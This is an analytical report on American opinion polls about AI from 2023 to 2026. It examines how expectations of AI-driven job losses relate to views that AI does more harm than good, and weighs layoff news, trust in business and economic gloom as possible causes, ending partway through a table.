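Like many people in the 2017 survey, a large share of Americans in the Bentley-Gallup surveys expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country but don't think it does more harm than good. In 2026, at least 40% of adults expected job losses but gave a neutral or favorable answer on harm. People who think AI does more harm than good are more likely than others to expect job losses. But when Gallup compared the two groups in 2024, most people who thought AI does more good than harm also expected job losses. The shares of adults who expect job losses and who see more harm than good both rose in 2026, although they had not moved together in earlier years.

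### The harm answer since 2023

| Wave | More harm than good | Equal amounts | More good than harm | Good minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% | −30 points |
| 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% | −18 points |
| 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% | −19 points |
| 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% | −30 points |

The balance between favorable and unfavorable answers is back where it was in 2023. The share saying AI does more harm than good rose eight points in 2026, while the middle answer fell five points and the favorable answer fell three. These are net changes between different samples.

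At least half of adults have chosen the middle answer in every wave. The three-way format probably isn't the only reason, as Americans seem unusually reluctant to take a side on AI. In the 2025 survey, 57% of adults said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while only 16% thought tariffs had an equal mix of good and bad effects on the economy. Adding the 9% who were unsure about tariffs brings the second figure to 25%.

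Americans who say they know more about AI are not reliably less likely to think it does more harm than good. In 2024, 9% of adults called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI, and 31% of that group saw more harm than good, the same share as among all adults. They were more likely than adults overall to see more good than harm (22%, compared with 13%) and less likely to choose the middle answer. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Americans who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable rose from 64% to 70%, and the share who see more harm than good also rose.

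Opinion also varied by race in the first wave, in 2023. Marken and Nicola's figures imply that 41% of White adults and 40% of Hispanic adults thought AI does more harm than good, compared with 33% of Black adults and 29% of Asian adults.

The largest change has been by age. This table's estimates for people aged 30 and older are again based on the assumption that under-30s are a fifth of adults.

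| AI does more harm than good | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Ages 30 and older (estimate) | about 43% | about 32% | about 30% | about 37% |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |

In 2023, young adults were much less likely than older adults to think AI does more harm than good. By 2025 they were more likely to think so, and in 2026 the gap was about ten percentage points. Gallup's 2025 report described adults over 30 as remaining less concerned than younger people, but 2025 was the first year they were less concerned.

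The 17-point rise among under-30s since 2023 is about twice as large as any plausible margin of error for a group of that size. Over the same period, the share among older adults fell by five or six points. These changes nearly cancel out, so the national figures for 2023 and 2026 are almost the same.

### How the same people answered both questions in 2024

In its article on the 2024 results, Gallup published part of a cross-tabulation, a table showing how people who gave one answer to one question answered another. Such a table is needed to tell whether the people who expect job losses are the same people who think AI does more harm than good, because national percentages can't show that overlap. Gallup called respondents "AI skeptics" if they said AI does more harm than good and "AI promoters" if they said it does more good than harm.

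Among skeptics, 88% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 59% of promoters. The 29-point difference is far too large to be sampling error, since its margin of error is about six points if both groups had the same design effect as the whole sample. The 59% figure also has a margin of about six points, so even at the low end of that range, a majority of promoters expected job losses.

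Gallup did not give a figure for the people who chose the middle answer, but the others determine it. The national share must equal the average of the three groups, weighted by their size. If *m* is the percentage of the middle group who expected job losses, then:

0.31 × 88 + 0.56 × *m* + 0.13 × 59 = 75

The skeptics contribute 27.3 points and the promoters 7.7, which leaves 40 for the middle group. Dividing 40 by 0.56 gives 71% or 72%, about halfway between the other two groups, though rounding in the published figures could move the result a point or two either way.

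Multiplying each group's size by its answers gives the full table for 2024, as shares of all adults:

| | Expected fewer jobs | Expected no effect or more jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 27% | 4% | 31% |
| Equal amounts | 40% | 16% | 56% |
| More good than harm | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

About 88% of the people who thought AI did more harm than good also expected job losses (27.3 of 31). But only 36% of the people who expected job losses thought AI did more harm than good (27.3 of 75), compared with 15% of everyone else (3.7 of 25). More than half of those who expected job losses thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and one in ten thought it did more good than harm.

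People who favor AI but expect fewer jobs may think the country can grow richer while employing fewer people, a view that was common by the fall of 2026. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a survey of more than 7,300 adults by the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience, in which people expected AI to expand the economy but not employment.

Gallup made the same comparison for trust. Among skeptics, 55% did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly, compared with 16% of promoters. Gallup noted that skeptics were more than three times as likely as promoters to give this answer, which sounds like a stronger link than the one with job losses, which 88% of skeptics and 59% of promoters expected. That impression depends partly on which answer one counts, because promoters were also more than three times as likely as skeptics not to expect job losses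 (41% to 12%).

The middle group's position differs between the two questions. Among all adults, 33% had no trust at all in business, and the calculation used for jobs puts the middle group's share at about 25%, much closer to the promoters' 16% than to the skeptics' 55%. Skeptics therefore differed from the majority more in their complete distrust of business than in their expectation of job losses, which most people shared. They made up about half of those with no trust at all, compared with just over a third of those who expected job losses.

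Gallup's later publications compare the two questions less directly. The 2025 report shows the answers to both by age group, and the article on the 2026 results reports them separately. In 2025, adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to add jobs, at 14%, and also the most likely to think it does more harm than good, at 36%. Gallup concluded that optimism about jobs does not necessarily mean a positive view of AI overall. That is true of the age group, but the two views could be held by entirely different people, because the percentages add up to only 50%.

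CBS News (2026) reported that in a March 2026 poll, people who expected AI to decrease jobs were relatively more likely to want the government to restrict it. CBS did not say how much more likely, and wanting restrictions is different from thinking AI is mostly harmful, but the result is in the same direction as the link in the 2024 survey.

### The overlap in 2026

Even without a cross-tabulation, the national figures for 2026 set limits on how many people hold both views. Suppose the overlap were as large as possible, so that every one of the 39% who think AI does more harm than good also expected job losses. They would account for 39 of the 79 points, and the other 40 would have to come from people who are neutral or favorable:

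79% − 39% = 40%

At least 40% of adults (with a margin of error of about three points) therefore expect job losses without saying that AI does more harm than good. They make up about two-thirds of the 61% of adults who are not skeptics. Treating the job-loss figure as a measure of hostility to AI would misread at least half of the people who expect job losses.

Some adults who think AI does more harm than good don't expect job losses, so the share who expect job losses without holding that view is probably higher than the minimum. If 88% of those who see more harm than good still expect job losses, as in 2024, about 34% of adults hold both views and about 45% expect job losses but don't think AI does more harm than good. In 2024, the national figures gave a minimum of 44%, and the actual share in the cross-tabulation was about 48%.

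Among adults under 30 in 2026, 75% expect job losses and 47% think AI does more harm than good, so at least 28% expect job losses without thinking AI does more harm than good. In 2023 that minimum was about 37%. It fell because the share who see more harm than good has grown more than the share who expect job losses.

### The two answers over time

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and the share who say AI does more harm than good moved in the same direction in only one of the three years between survey waves. If people judged AI mainly by whether they expected it to reduce jobs, the two shares should rise and fall together.

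| Group and period | Change in job-loss expectation | Change in harm-over-good view |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, 2023 to 2024 | 0 points | −9 points |
| All adults, 2024 to 2025 | −2 points | 0 points |
| All adults, 2025 to 2026 | +6 points | +8 points |
| Ages 18–29, 2023 to 2025 | about −5 points | +6 points |
| Ages 18–29, 2025 to 2026 | +13 points | +11 points |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell by nearly a quarter, while the share who expected AI job losses did not change. Between 2023 and 2025, adults under 30 became less likely to expect job losses but more likely to think AI mostly harmful. Both changes among adults under 30 are small enough to be sampling error, so they are weaker evidence than the national figures for 2023 and 2024.

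Adults aged 30 and older were about three percentage points more likely to expect AI job losses in 2026 than in 2023, but five or six points less likely to say AI does more harm than good.

In 2026, the two increases came from somewhat different age groups. Adults under 30 and those aged 45 to 59 accounted for most of the rise in the job-loss expectation, while the view that AI does more harm than good rose more widely. Gallup reports that the harm view rose 11 points among under-30s, the most of any age group, so it rose by at most 11 points among people aged 45 to 59. Even at that maximum, the two groups would have added about 2.2 and 2.8 points to the eight-point national rise, leaving three points to everyone else. The remaining groups make up about 55% of adults, so the share of them holding the harm view must have risen by roughly five points or more, while the share expecting job losses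 rose by only about two.

Pew Research Center surveys, which ask different questions, show a similar separation: expectations of job losses have risen while general concern about AI has changed little. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Pew's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

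Pew's flat figures also raise doubt about how much Americans' overall opinion of AI worsened in 2026. Quinnipiac University, like Gallup, found that it did worsen. In March 2026, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Pew asks whether people feel more concerned than excited, while Gallup and Quinnipiac ask whether AI does more harm than good, so someone who was already more concerned in 2025 could have come to judge AI more harshly without changing their answer to Pew.

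The link between individuals' answers in 2024 was clear but too weak to make the two national figures move closely together, so it is consistent with their loose connection over time. If the percentage expecting job losses within each of the three groups had been the same in 2023 as in 2024, the nine-point fall in the share saying AI does more harm than good would have lowered the share expecting job losses by only about two points. The margin of error on that year's change was about 2.4 points, so the survey could easily have missed such a fall.

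### How much of one rise the other accounts for

The 2024 cross-tabulation allows a rough estimate of how closely the two increases in 2026 were related. The method is to keep the 2024 rates fixed, change the group sizes, and calculate how the share giving the other answer changes.

To go from jobs to harm, start with the people who expected fewer jobs in 2024, of whom 36.4% thought AI did more harm than good. Among everyone else, the share was 14.9%, a difference of 21.5 points. In 2026, the group expecting fewer jobs grew by six people in every 100 adults, and the other group shrank by six. If those six took on the typical opinions of the group they joined, the national harm-over-good view would rise by:

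6 × 0.215 ≈ 1.3 points

The actual rise was eight points, so the change in the job answer accounts for about a sixth of it.

To go from harm to jobs, start with the changes in the three groups. Skeptics increased by eight points, the middle group shrank by five, and promoters shrank by three. Using the 2024 share of each group that expected job losses, the national job-loss expectation would change by:

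(8 × 0.88) − (5 × 0.715) − (3 × 0.59) ≈ 1.7 points

That is a little over a quarter of the actual six-point rise.

Most of each increase must therefore have happened within the groups. People who expected job losses and people who didn't both became more likely to think AI does more harm than good, or at least one group changed a great deal. For example, if the gap between the groups stayed at 21.5 points, the share holding that view would have had to rise from about 37% to 43% or 44% among people expecting job losses, and from about 15% to 22% among everyone else.

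The calculation's main weakness is that it uses rates from 2024, and the link may have become stronger since then. But even if the 21.5-point difference had doubled by 2026, the rise in the job-loss expectation would account for only 2.6 of the eight points. Sampling error also makes little difference. If the job-loss expectation had really risen by nine points, the top of its likely range, the original calculation would give 1.9 points. Even with a perfect link, in which everyone who expected job losses was a skeptic and nobody else was, the measured rise could account for no more than six of the eight points.

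These sums do not prove what caused either rise. The 1.3 points would be the same whether fear for jobs turned people against AI, dislike of AI made people gloomier about jobs, or a third influence, such as alarming news, did both. An experiment that changed one view and then measured the other could help separate these explanations. The calculation also treats everyone who expects fewer jobs as having the same expectation, which could make it seriously misleading.

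### People may expect larger losses than before

The jobs question doesn't measure the size of the expected loss, so someone who thought in 2025 that AI would eliminate 1% of jobs and now thinks it will eliminate 20% gave the same answer both times. That person could well have switched from the middle answer to "more harm than good" because of jobs, but the accounting above would attribute the switch to something else. This could be true of many people, since 73% of adults already expected a decrease in 2025.

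A simple model shows how much difference it could make. Suppose every adult has a figure in mind for how much AI will change the number of jobs, and these figures form a bell curve. People whose figure is below zero answer "decrease". Suppose also that people think AI does more harm than good only if they expect a job loss larger than some fixed cutoff, and that nothing else affects this opinion.

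In 2025, 73% of people were below zero and 31% were past the cutoff. If the figures follow a bell curve, zero is 0.61 standard deviations above the average and the cutoff is 0.50 below it (a standard deviation measures how spread out the figures are). To raise the share below zero to 79%, everyone's figure has to move 0.19 standard deviations toward larger losses. The cutoff is then 0.30 below the average, and 38% of people are past it.

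The actual figure in 2026 was 39%. Larger expected job losses could therefore explain almost the whole rise in the view that AI does more harm than good, even though jobs account for only 1.3 points in the fixed-rate calculation. The results differ so much because most of the people who cross the cutoff in the model had already answered "decrease" the year before.

The model fits earlier years less well. The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024. To produce that drop in the model, everyone's figure would have to move 0.24 standard deviations toward smaller losses. That would also reduce the share expecting job losses from 75% to about 67%, but it stayed at 75%.

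The model can still fit the 2024 results if everyone's expected change shrank by about a fifth that year and nobody's changed direction. The harm-over-good view would then fall by nine points and the job-loss expectation would stay the same. But if both the average and the spread of people's expectations can change freely from year to year, the model can fit almost any pair of national percentages, including the opposite movements among young adults. To test the model, Gallup would need to ask how many jobs people expect AI to eliminate.

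Other polling suggests that people who expect AI to cause job losses vary a lot in how seriously they take them. In a February poll by YouGov and *The Economist*, about two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. When YouGov later asked how worried people were about AI's effect on the jobs they and their families depend on, 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat worried, 25% slightly worried and 24% not worried at all, according to its *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*. This evidence is only indirect, because the second question was about family jobs rather than jobs nationwide.

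Expected job losses cannot fully explain why people think AI does more harm than good. In 2024, 12% of those who held that view, or about 4% of all adults, did not expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Some of them may have been thinking of lower pay, or of employers using AI to decide whom to hire, but others must have had in mind harms unrelated to work.

### Harms other than fewer jobs

Many Americans also expect AI to cause harms other than job loss. In a June 2025 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53% said AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% said it would make them better. Half expected it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and only 5% expected an improvement.

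Elon University in North Carolina surveyed adults from May 14 to 18, 2026, just after Gallup finished its interviews. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents expected AI to weaken bonds between people a lot or somewhat. Among those who used chatbots and similar tools, 39% said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers, and 22% said they had felt manipulated by it.

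One of Elon's questions touches on both jobs and other harms. Respondents had to choose between two statements, and 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36% agreed that it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. People could worry about losing the meaning of their work even if the number of jobs stayed the same, so this worry could raise the share who say AI does more harm than good without changing the share who expect job losses. The 64% is higher than Gallup's 39% partly because Elon offered no middle answer.

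Quinnipiac University's poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also found that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives and on education, but that they were divided about health care. In comments published by Bentley University, Marco Marabelli, a professor of computer information systems there, said that young people care more than older people about environmental problems and that AI's data centers need large amounts of electricity and water. Gallup did not ask people for their reasons, so none of this establishes which harms they had in mind when they answered its question.

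In the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey, 66% of adults under 30 had a negative view of businesses using AI to create advertisements. The share was 51% among people between 30 and 44 and 46% among those 60 and older, and it was lowest, at 38%, among people aged 45 to 59. Young adults also objected most to AI-generated people and voices, which 73% called unacceptable even when the company discloses their use.

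People aged 45 to 59 are the age group least bothered by AI advertising, yet they are more likely than average to expect job losses, at 84%. Compared with them, people under 30 are nine points less likely to expect job losses but 28 points more likely to dislike the advertisements. Some of that dislike may still be about work, since AI can replace actors and illustrators, but greater pessimism about the country's jobs does not explain it.

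## What may have caused the rise between 2025 and 2026

The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. The Bentley-Gallup survey has no question about why people expect this, so it cannot establish what caused the rise. However, the timing and the age groups involved help narrow down the explanations. The share hardly changed from 2023 to 2025, and the increase the following year was mostly among adults under 30 and those aged 45 to 59.

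News of layoffs blamed on AI fits the timing of the rise best. Pessimism about the economy probably contributed, but it explains the view that AI does more harm than good better than it explains the expectation of job losses. There is weaker evidence that Americans became more pessimistic about AI because they came to see it as more capable, trust business less, or know more about the technology.

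### Layoffs blamed on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that U.S. employers announce each month and the reasons they give. From 2023, when the firm began tracking AI as a reason, through the end of 2025, employers attributed 71,825 cuts to AI, 54,836 of them in 2025, according to its *2025 Year-End Challenger Report*. The firm's *Challenger Report* (2026) for April adds another 49,135.

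| Period | Announced job cuts blamed on AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 together | 16,989 |
| 2025 | 54,836 |
| January to April 2026 | 49,135 |

In the 16 months before the 2026 survey, employers blamed AI for about 104,000 job cuts, six times as many as in the previous two years. Those cuts amount to less than 0.1% of the country's jobs, so few of Gallup's respondents can have lost work this way. If the layoffs changed opinion, they did so mainly through the news.

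When Gallup ran the 2025 survey that spring, the main layoff story was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting program. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025) attributes 284,044 planned layoffs in the first five months of the year to DOGE and 20,000 to "technological updates", a category that included AI.

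AI became a prominent reason for job cuts in fall 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that employers blamed it for 31,039 cuts in October. The monthly number then varied widely, falling to 142 in December, but AI was the most cited reason in March and April 2026. Employers cited it for 26% of April's cuts.

The April figures came out on May 7, during Gallup's May 4 to 11 interviews. Local stations covered them the same day, including FOX 10 Phoenix in *April job cuts up nearly 40%* (2026), and the national coverage included CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. Some respondents would have seen such a headline days or hours before Gallup asked them about AI and jobs. Comparing answers from before and after May 7 would be a simple test of whether the coverage affected them.

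Employers announced half as many job cuts in the first four months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025, but they attributed many more cuts to AI. The total fell largely because the federal cuts had ended. Excluding government jobs, announced cuts still fell by about 10%, from roughly 320,000 to 289,000.

#### Warnings from company leaders

Some of the best-known warnings about AI job losses also came between the two surveys. On May 28, 2025, about two weeks after Gallup finished that year's interviews, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. On June 17, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees in a memo that AI would probably shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years.

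People in the industry disagree about how AI will affect jobs. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil places Amodei among "the alarmed", who expect large and rapid harm to workers, and the investor Marc Andreessen among "the excited", who expect AI to create more opportunities than it eliminates. But the public may find a warning more credible when it comes from someone who sells AI, since it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Such a warning can also work as advertising for a powerful product.

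Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs, which could help explain why adults under 30 changed their answers most. Marco Marabelli, the Bentley professor, said on the Bentley University website that students and young professionals fear their future depends on how far companies use AI instead of people. The warnings and layoffs do not explain as easily why opinion moved among people aged 45 to 59 but apparently not among those in their thirties and early forties.

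#### Employers may not be giving the real reason

A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to blame AI for layoffs, because they then look like progress. Economists often dismissed such explanations as "AI-washing" but were taking the threat to jobs more seriously by April 2026, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). Investors can also reward companies for talking about AI. CBS News gave the example of the sneaker maker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move into AI.

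A layoff can also be connected to AI without AI doing the worker's job. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, said companies are moving the money for these jobs to AI whether or not it replaces the workers. The figures also count announced layoffs. CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, advises caution because the figures don't separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

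*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Verizon, HP, IBM and Block among the large companies that have cited AI for layoffs since 2025. Yet it found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on layoffs or job postings in the occupations most exposed to it. The companies' explanations may still affect public opinion, because someone who reads that Amazon is cutting jobs because of AI can become more pessimistic even if the real reason was something else.

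#### A poll that did not move

Another poll found no increase in the job-loss expectation as layoff news accumulated, which is some evidence against the news having caused the rise. Just Capital, a nonprofit that studies what the public wants from companies, asked Americans three times between fall 2025 and April 2026 how AI would affect unemployment. Each time, about 58% expected AI to increase it, according to Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026).

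Over the same months, the share who thought AI would be good for society within five years rose from 58% to 70%. Just Capital's last interviews took place from April 20 to 27, only a week before Gallup's began, so the two polls also differ on the direction of general opinion. This may be partly because Just Capital asked about the next five years and Gallup asked about what AI does now.

The flat unemployment figure is evidence against a large, sudden increase caused by the layoffs of March and April 2026, but it does not rule out the layoff explanation. The poll's latest round included 1,000 adults. With samples of that size, a change of up to about four points could be chance, so the poll could have missed a modest rise. The poll also began in the fall, and opinion may already have shifted over the summer, after the warnings from Amodei and Jassy.

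### A higher opinion of AI's abilities

People who come to think AI can do a job as well as a person have good reason to expect employers to use it. In 2026, Gallup repeated a question from 2023 about whether AI does various tasks better than, about as well as, or worse than people.

Fewer Americans now think AI is worse than people at driving a car (down seven percentage points), giving financial advice (down six) and providing medical advice (down five). All three drops exceed the margin of error, which is about three points for a comparison between the two years. Most of the people who no longer said "worse" moved to "about as well", and the share who think AI does these tasks better than people changed little.

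That kind of change could easily affect expectations about jobs, because an employer could replace a financial adviser with software that is only equally good if it costs much less. But Gallup found almost no change for hiring recommendations, and more people still think AI does worse than humans on the tasks in the question. The share who say AI is better at helping students with homework or studying rose from 26% to 29%, a difference about as large as its margin of error.

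The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation, because Gallup's comparison covers three years and the job-loss expectation did not rise during the first two. If respect for AI's abilities grew steadily from 2023 to 2026, the expectation of job losses should have grown steadily too. The explanation works only if most of the change in opinion about AI's abilities came in the last year, or if people needed time to connect what AI can do with what employers will do.

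The changes are also rather small. Suppose people who think AI drives as well as a person are 29 points more likely to expect job losses than people who think it drives worse. That gap would equal the one in 2024 between people who saw mostly harm in AI and people who saw mostly good. A seven-point shift in opinion about driving would then raise the national share expecting job losses by only two points over three years.

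Most Americans also don't seem to expect especially fast AI progress. From April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Gallup conducted its survey in the same weeks, so a large majority of the public could expect AI to reduce jobs while also expecting slower progress than experts did.

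### Distrust of companies that use AI

AI's effect on jobs depends partly on how employers choose to use it. A company can use AI to help its workers produce more, or to produce the same amount with fewer workers. People who trust companies less should therefore be more likely to expect job losses.

Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 23% in 2024 and 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. The share of Americans expecting AI job losses moved in the opposite direction in the last two years, dipping in 2025 and rising in 2026, as we would expect if this explanation were correct.

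However, the change in trust was too small to be the main cause of the rise. Trust in 2026 was halfway between its 2024 and 2025 levels, and in those years 75% and 73% of Americans, respectively, expected job losses. If trust were the main influence, about 74% would have expected them in 2026, five points below the actual result.

Distrust of business fits the rise much better among adults under 30, the age group whose expectation of job losses rose most. The share with at least some trust in business fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Both changes are slightly larger than their margins of error, given the group sizes that seem likely for this survey. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, trust among everyone else fell by only two or three points.

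The two changes could still have a common cause, such as the layoff news. A 24-year-old who cannot find work and reads that companies are replacing junior staff with AI might both lose trust in business and become more pessimistic about jobs.

### General gloom

Some of the change may have had little to do with AI. People who are worried about prices or unhappy with the government may answer almost any question about the future more pessimistically, including one about AI and jobs.

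Answers to several other questions in the Bentley-Gallup survey became more negative. Gallup reports a four-point fall in positive views of business, and the share of Americans who don't trust the federal government to act in society's interest rose from 69% to 74%. Eight in ten think businesses have raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits. According to Bentley's highlights, however, more Americans across party lines now see business benefits in a diverse workforce.

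Confidence in the economy fell much further. Gallup measures it every month in a separate telephone poll, and in May 2026 its Economic Confidence Index stood at −45, the lowest since October 2022. Gallup's *Economic Confidence Sinks Further, Worst Since 2022* (2026) reports that inflation was rising and that gas prices had jumped because the U.S. conflict with Iran disrupted oil supplies.

The index runs from −100 to +100 and averages two differences. One is the share of people who call economic conditions excellent or good, minus the share who call them poor. The other is the share who think conditions are getting better, minus the share who think they are getting worse. For May 2026:

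[(16 − 49) + (20 − 76)] / 2 = −44.5

The monthly shares in Gallup (2026) allow the same calculation for each May in which the Bentley-Gallup survey covered AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Confidence Index, May | −43 | −34 | about −18 | −45 |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| AI will reduce jobs | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

Falling economic confidence may have contributed to the rise, since confidence dropped about 27 points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Answers about whether AI does more harm than good fit this explanation fairly well. About 40% of Americans said it does more harm in the two years when confidence was lowest, compared with 31% in the other two. But that share didn't change between 2024 and 2025, even though confidence improved by 16 points.

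Answers to the jobs question match Americans' gloom less closely. Americans were almost as gloomy in May 2023 as in May 2026, but the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs was four percentage points lower in 2023. Gloom could explain some of the rise since 2025, but something else would have to explain those four points. Four pairs of figures are far too few to separate the two influences precisely.

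When Gallup asked Americans in May 2026 to name the country's most important problem, 15% named inflation or the cost of living, 1% named unemployment or jobs, and less than 0.5% named advances in computers or technology. If worry about the economy affected answers about AI in the Bentley-Gallup survey, it probably did so by making people more pessimistic in general, since few seem to have been preoccupied with a shortage of jobs.

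A breakdown by party would better test whether the mood about the economy drove the rise in the job-loss expectation. From February to May, economic confidence fell 33 points among Republicans, 29 among independents and 13 among Democrats. If that mood drove the rise, Republicans and independents should have changed their answers more than Democrats did. Gallup's published results for the jobs question do not include this breakdown. Trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans, but that could be chance.

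### Does knowing more about AI make people dislike it?

A few days after Gallup published its results, Wilkins (2026) concluded in *The More People Learn About AI*, an article for the technology news site Futurism, that learning about AI puts people off it. Wilkins based this on two changes between 2024 and 2026: the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% to 70%, and opinion of AI had become more negative.

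Two years earlier, Gallup's Stephanie Marken had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same survey. After concern about harm fell from 40% to 31%, she connected the improvement to Americans' growing familiarity with AI (Bentley-Gallup, 2024). Familiarity grew in both periods, but opinion first improved and then worsened, so the national trend alone doesn't show how familiarity affects opinion.

Comparing individuals is more informative. In 2024, Gallup found that people who said they knew more about AI were generally less concerned about its effects. Even among those who said they were extremely knowledgeable, though, nearly seven in ten had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 77% of all adults.

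If that pattern still held in 2026, the growth in knowledge should have made national opinion slightly more favorable. If 28% of people who consider themselves knowledgeable and 36% of everyone else think AI does more harm than good, and 64% of adults are in the first group, the national figure is 31%, as it was in 2024. Raising that group's share to 70% lowers the figure by half a point. The actual figure rose by eight points, so opinion must have worsened among people who already considered themselves knowledgeable, among those who didn't, or both.

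Self-rated knowledge is also a poor guide to what people know. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) paid people in the United States, Germany and Italy for correct answers about AI and automation. In one question, respondents chose whether chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by following a fixed set of rules, or by copying the way the human brain works. Only 24% chose prediction, the correct answer, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

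#### The effect of using AI

Familiarity can also come from using AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report an online experiment on 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. Participants assigned to use generative AI did not become more worried about their own risk from it, and they became more positive about the technology.

Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 U.S. workers in six rounds from December 2024 to March 2026. Workers who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Each additional ten hours of use per week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group.

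Workers with above-average fear were also more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, while the less fearful were more likely to use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues think people become worried when they watch AI perform a central part of their job. That is plausible, but the survey didn't assign anyone to use AI, so something else could explain the worry. For example, two people in the same broad occupation can have different duties, and the one whose duties AI can handle will probably both use it more and have more reason to worry.

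The short British experiment and the American survey are compatible, because people may enjoy an hour with a chatbot but find it unsettling to watch one write their code for months. But growth in use was too small to explain much of the change between 2025 and 2026. The share of U.S. workers using generative AI on the job rose from about 30% in early 2025 to the mid or high 30s, then leveled off. If seven in every 100 workers had started using it and their estimates had risen from 18% to 25%, the average for all workers would have risen by about half a percentage point.

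### Experiments that tell people about job losses

Surveys a year apart cannot separate the effect of layoff news from the effects of everything else that happened in between. Researchers can isolate the effect of information by running an experiment in which they choose at random who receives it. If people who read about job losses then answer differently from people who didn't, what they read is the likely reason.

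#### Deadlines for human-level AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of executives' warnings. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 U.S. adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

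Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated how worried they were about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as job retraining and a universal basic income. Reading a forecast with an earlier date did not generally make people more worried, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had not read one, but no difference in policy views.

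UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the increase in concern as modest. Only one of the three dates, 2060, raised worry significantly by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more credible than a claim that AI would replace them within a few years. If so, a dramatic warning like Amodei's, which covers the next one to five years, might have less effect than one would expect.

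The experiment could have missed small effects. Each of its four groups had about 610 people, so on a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly, two groups would have to differ by almost six points to exceed the margin of error. Gallup's national rise was only six points. The experiment also took place in March 2024, more than a year before employers began blaming AI for layoffs in large numbers. People may find it easier to dismiss a forecast than a report that a well-known company has cut thousands of jobs.

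The weak effect on policy views is consistent with Zhang's earlier work. In three experiments summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), she made people more aware of workplace automation and found no increase in support for policies to prepare workers for it.

#### Political statements about AI

Battiston and colleagues found larger effects in a much bigger experiment, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious political statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about AI and automation, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and why.

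| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
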